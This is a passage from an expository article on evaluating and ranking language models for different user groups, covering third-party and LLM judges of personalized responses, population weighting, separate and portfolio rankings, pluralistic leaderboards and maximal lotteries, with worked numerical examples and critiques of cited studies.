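This is enough to detect the kind of reversal Itzhak and colleagues found, but would miss many smaller changes. If the votes vary 1.71 times as much as independent votes, as they did on Arena, the figure in the first row rises to 0.42 logits. Detecting a shift of 0.2 logits would take about 15,700 main votes, and detecting a shift of seven points, the gap at the top of Arena's leaderboard, would take about 390,000. Each prompt gets only 15 votes per context, which is too few to test prompts individually.

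The analyst should begin with a joint test of all six models. Letting the models' strengths differ between the two contexts adds five parameters, so the likelihood ratio statistic has to exceed 11.1. The 1,200 responses are also enough to fit the factor model, whereas the six models alone would be too few. Testing how well the models use a description would require a second set of responses and another 6,000 votes, which would cost about $5,600.

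### Judging for oneself and judging for someone else

A crossed design needs third parties to judge the responses, because a real user can't vote once as a beginner and once as an expert. Its results therefore depend on how well people or LLM judges can predict what a described user would prefer.

People and models given a user's profile predict that user's preferences only moderately well. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave crowdworkers and GPT-4 profiles of survey respondents and asked them which of two answers each respondent had given to an opinion question. The majority of three crowdworkers was right in 190 of 300 cases and GPT-4 in 187, where guessing would give about 150. GPT-4 did better at predicting actual preferences between chatbot responses in the PRISM dataset, getting about 73% right. But it did equally well when it saw only the least informative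 item in the profile (723 of 995, compared with 720 of 991 for the full profile). It was probably picking the response that most people like, which requires no knowledge of the user.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM judge given the query and the facts about the user matched 59.6% of users' clear preferences. Users repeated 74% of such choices after three days. By the same rough calculation as before, a judge that always knew the user's usual favorite would score about 85%, so users' inconsistency explains only part of the judge's errors. A model trained on other users' judgments scored 72.8%.

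Real users also object to things that outsiders overlook. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's interests. It did well with synthetic users and LLM judges, but interviews with 21 computer scientists who used it revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed, such as suggestions that narrowed the report too much. Four LLM judges given the same information as the users predicted the users' satisfaction no better than a constant guess. Of 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference, only two had run tests with real end users.

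Human third parties have trouble with this task too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged which of two systems a described user would find more satisfying. They agreed in 47% of cases, or 65% when neither called a tie. Some of the student judges in Itzhak and colleagues' study struggled to tell whether a response satisfied technical preferences that they didn't share or understand. Third parties can do much better with definite faults, as the human annotators in *PersEvalBench* did.

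Users aren't always the best judges either. The girl recovering from anorexia might well prefer the advice that tells her to track her weight, and a beginner may not notice that a program is insecure. Balepur and colleagues also note that users have to predict how useful a report will be, which is difficult. Only the user's vote directly measures what the user likes, but a qualified third party who knows the circumstances is often a better judge of safety or correctness.

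To evaluate how well responses fit a user's purpose, it makes sense to combine judgments from real users and third parties. About 300 real users could each judge one pair of responses to their own query and approve a short description of themselves. Third parties would then judge the same pairs using those descriptions. If the third parties match the users' votes nearly as often as users match their own earlier votes when they judge the same pair again, the results of the larger crossed experiment are believable. Otherwise, those results describe how people imagine beginners and experts.

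### Objections to context-aware evaluation

No evaluation can cover every context or every prompt, but sampling helps with both. An evaluation with two contexts supports conclusions only about those two. If an operator instead draws 60 users at random and the ranking of two models is the same for all of them, it is unlikely that more than 5% of users would reverse it, because the chance of drawing none of those users would be less than 0.95<sup>60</sup>, which is below 0.05. However, establishing the ranking for each user takes many votes. A hierarchical model like HUMAINE's can share information between users, but estimates for rare kinds of user will still be unreliable.

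A description of a user also leaves out most of what a real person knows and wants. The problem is worse when a language model plays the user. Caban reports an experiment in which AI agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer, and the simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Evaluators who all read the same misleading description may agree with each other and still be wrong about the user, so high agreement can't replace the check against real users' votes.

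More detail doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can lead evaluators to count satisfied constraints, and using more of a description doesn't necessarily make a response better. When models in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were told to use personal facts wherever possible, users preferred the response without them by 49% to 35%. The LLM judges chose responses that used personal facts much more often than the users did. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators rated 55% of personalized responses no better than generic ones, while LLM judges widely rated them as better. An operator can test whether format affects the result by giving some evaluators a short paragraph about the user and others the same facts as a list, then checking whether the winner changes.

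Ratings are hardest to compare across groups when they concern contested values. Suppose two groups of evaluators rate how "respectful" responses about religion are, and one group takes respect to mean deference while the other takes it to mean candor. Any anchor would look respectful to one group and not to the other. King and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure, including theirs, can make measures comparable if a concept means completely different things in different cultures. The operator could ask narrower questions, such as whether a response states a believer's position accurately, and look for anchors that fit them. The ratings of respect would still show which responses each group prefers, but a higher average in one group would not show that it received more respectful responses.

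## What to publish when one ranking does not fit everyone

An evaluation can pass its invariance tests even though beginners and experts prefer different models. Collecting more votes will then measure the disagreement more precisely, but it won't produce a ranking that suits both groups. The operator can publish one ranking for a stated mix of users, or instead publish several rankings, a more representative shortlist or a set of probabilities.

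### Weighting to a stated population

To weight a ranking, an analyst calculates the result within each group and then averages the groups according to their shares of a target population. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes from people under 40 and in 45% of votes from older people. If a share *w* of the target population is under 40, A's weighted share of the votes is

0.6*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) = 0.45 + 0.15*w*

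A wins if more than a third of the users are under 40. A university should therefore choose A and a pension adviser should probably choose B, even though both are using the same votes.

The choice of target population can matter more than the weighting method. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted one consumer survey in several ways. The versions weighted to AI users gave very similar results. Weighting to the general population instead lowered ChatGPT's share as people's main assistant from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%. HUMAINE weights its leaderboard to the US and UK censuses, so it describes what the average adult would prefer, which may differ from what the average chatbot user prefers. If an operator also publishes the results for each group, readers can apply their own weights.

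The operator also has to say what it averages. Petrova and colleagues average the models' strengths, which gives more influence to groups whose votes are lopsided and can produce a different winner than averaging votes. Suppose 30% of users choose A over B 95% of the time, and the other 70% choose A 30% of the time. A gets 49.5% of the weighted votes and loses, but the weighted average of the logits is 0.3 × 2.94 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.29, which puts A ahead.

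Weighting also reduces precision. If 900 of 1,000 votes come from people under 40 and the target is an equal split between younger and older people, each older person's vote counts nine times as much as a younger person's. The effective number of votes is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 360 here. In the consumer survey, weighting to the general population reduced the effective sample from roughly 2,000 people to about 620.

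This method assumes that the voters in each group have the same preferences as the group's other members. Even if they do, the resulting ranking may suit the average user but serve a large minority badly.

### Separate rankings

Fitting a separate ranking to each group's votes makes the results more relevant to users but less precise. Khalaf and colleagues analyse Arena votes on 23 models, including 26,172 votes on English prompts and 2,565 on Chinese prompts. If each language's votes were spread evenly over all pairs of models, the estimated gap between two closely matched models would have a standard error of about 10 points in English and 33 in Chinese. A 40-point lead would therefore be convincing in English but could easily be due to chance in Chinese.

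Khalaf and colleagues also look for pairs of models that different language groups rank in opposite orders. For the five most divided pairs, two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their votes had opposite favorites 42% to 47% of the time. In one of these pairs, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers preferred Gemini. But this comparison had only 5 Chinese votes, 10 Russian and 17 Polish. If two models were equally good in all four languages, all four groups would share a favorite by chance only about one time in eight. The five pairs were also chosen as the most divided of 253, so they are weak evidence of real reversals.

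An operator could publish separate rankings only for groups with enough votes, and use a hierarchical model like HUMAINE's to pull the estimates for smaller groups toward the overall result. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method that *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes, predicts a separate ranking for each prompt.

Separate rankings assume that one set of strengths describes everyone in a group. Readers also need to know which ranking applies to them, and that isn't obvious for a Polish programmer who wants help with a poem.

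### A small portfolio of rankings

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes publishing a few rankings that together fit most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it assigns the model that won at least a 1 − λ chance of winning, which is 65% when λ = 0.35. The goal is to find the smallest set of rankings such that at least one of them covers each vote in a chosen share ν of all votes.

The candidates are 389 rankings, fitted to all the votes and to groups defined by language, language family, task and their combinations. A greedy algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on until it reaches the target. This can take more rankings than necessary. Suppose there are ten votes, and ranking P covers votes 1 to 5, Q covers 6 to 10, and R covers 3 to 8. The greedy algorithm starts with R because it covers six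 votes, and then needs both P and Q to cover the rest. An integer program, which searches for the smallest set, would choose just P and Q, but it can take much longer on large problems.

On the Arena data, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. The paper concludes that nearly all users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

The coverage figure doesn't support this conclusion, because random rankings could do about as well. Suppose five rankings each put the models in random order with large gaps between them. Each ranking has a 50% chance of placing the winner of any particular vote above the loser, so at least one of the five will cover the vote with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 96.9%. A ranking with large gaps and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, even if people voted by tossing a coin. The greedy algorithm's five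 rankings at λ = 0.35 came from narrow groups, such as Thai prompts and Dutch creativity prompts, and rankings fitted to few votes tend to have exaggerated gaps. The global ranking covers few votes largely because its scores are close together, and a good ranking shouldn't give either of two evenly matched models a 65% chance of winning.

Coverage also counts a vote if any ranking in the portfolio fits it, and that ranking is chosen after the vote is known. A Thai ranking can cover an English speaker's vote, even though that person would have had no reason to consult it. A fairer test would assign each user a ranking in advance, for example by language and task, and then check how well it predicts new votes.

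The same paper selects portfolios of models, which are easier to use. The greedy method's six models covered 61% of votes and the integer program's covered 39%, compared with 21% for the top six in the global ranking. Three of those top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a more varied list should be expected to cover more. Each vote compares only two models, so to decide whether a third would have satisfied the voter, the paper infers the voter's other preferences from the rankings that fit the vote. The coverage figures for models therefore depend on the same noisy rankings.

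The portfolio method treats every vote as the real preference of a separate user. If somebody votes for A on Monday and B on Thursday, the method searches for a ranking to fit each vote.

### Leaderboards that represent large groups

Many people use a leaderboard as a shortlist and try the top few models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a condition for such lists, called local stability. It requires that, for any model outside the top *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users prefer that model to every model in the top *k*. The condition must hold for every *k*, so that it applies however many models a reader tries.

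In the divided population described earlier, 60% of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry top three fails the condition because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the one third allowed. Moving f up to third place fixes this, because the top three then include each user's favorite. But 60% of users rank f last, so readers who assume that third place means third best on average would be misled, and the operator would have to explain what the order means.

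The proposed algorithm builds a list in rounds. In each round, it adds models that serve many of the remaining users well, then sets aside the users who are now satisfied. To make a full ranking, the algorithm can create lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and join them, leaving out repeats.

The mathematical guarantee is weak at practical list sizes. For a single list of *k* models, the share of users who prefer some outside model can be at most slightly more than 16/*k*. For a full ranking, the limit is about 64/*k*. Both limits exceed 100% when *k* is 10, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the top ten of any leaderboard.

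The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on Arena votes, with 20 models and 20 kinds of user, one for each of the largest prompt categories. When users of the same kind had very similar preferences, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five, while the new rankings never did. When preferences varied widely within each kind, the Bradley–Terry ranking also satisfied local stability. Real users ask about several topics, so they are probably less divided than the simulated ones.

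The new method also needs far more votes from each person. In one simulated run, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* sampled 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. Arena's early users cast an average of fewer than three votes each. The algorithm has to choose each pair based on earlier answers, so an operator can't apply it to votes already collected.

The guarantee assumes that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes according to it. The ten people who judged the same responses twice, three days apart, changed about a third of their choices. With that much inconsistency, the algorithm could easily misidentify which users a list satisfies.

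### Maximal lotteries

A lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. A lottery is maximal if a model drawn from it wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent.

Suppose 40% of users rank three models A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 25% rank them B, C, A. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each model loses to one of the others.

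| Comparison | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75 to 25 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 65 to 35 | 0.3 |
| C against A | 60 to 40 | 0.2 |

In a three-model cycle, the lottery picks each model with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here already add up to 1, so A gets 0.3, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.5. The lottery then wins 50% of the time against each model. Against B, for example, it wins 0.3 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 35% = 50% of the time, counting B against itself as an even contest. Bradley–Terry would rank A first, although 60% of users prefer C to A.

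Unlike a Borda count, a maximal lottery doesn't change when a developer adds a near-copy of its own model, except that the copies share the original's probability. But small changes in the votes can have large effects. If A beat C by 51 to 49, A would beat both rivals and get 100% of the probability. If A lost by 49 to 51, A would get only 37% and C 61%. A lottery that gives one model 100% therefore doesn't show that users agree, or even that the model is far ahead.

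Khalaf and colleagues address this with robust lotteries, which protect against changes in the mix of users. The analyst chooses how much population weight could shift between groups, and a linear program finds the lottery with the best result under the worst such shift. If any shift is allowed, this in effect selects the lottery that gives the worst-served group the best result.

The researchers tested this on Arena votes in the same four languages, where the robust lottery produced the four-model mix described earlier. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served languages and slightly lowered it for the best-served. The gap between the win rates on the original and held-out votes fell from about 6 percentage points to 2, so the robust lotteries depended less on quirks of the sample.

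The choice of additional models is less certain. An analysis of 200 resampled datasets also gave weight to o3, which isn't in that mix. There are about ten Chinese votes per pair of models, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A method that protects the worst-served group can easily respond to noise in the smallest group.

Lotteries don't need a single ranking of the models, but they rely on the measured margins being real. Robust lotteries also rely on the analyst having chosen the right groups. A company that spreads requests over several models could use the probabilities directly, but they are less helpful to a person who wants one chatbot. Lotteries also don't match users to models, so a Polish speaker might get a model that mainly suits English speakers.

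### Votes that answer different questions

All these methods treat votes as valid preferences, so none of them can correct for groups understanding the question differently. In the earlier example of depth and brevity, model X got 9% of novices' votes and 90% of experts', either because the groups wanted different things or because they interpreted "helpful" differently.

If the groups are the same size, weighting gives X 49.5% of the votes in both cases, and a maximal lottery puts all the probability on Y. A robust lottery splits the probability almost equally between X and Y. Separate rankings put Y first for novices and X first for experts, and a portfolio would probably contain the same two rankings.

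Separate rankings help both groups if novices and experts really want different things. But if they only interpret the question differently, a novice who follows the novices' ranking gets a model that other novices chose for its speed, even if this novice values depth as much as an expert does. The operator would then need to replace "helpful" with narrower questions and collect new votes before choosing any of these methods.
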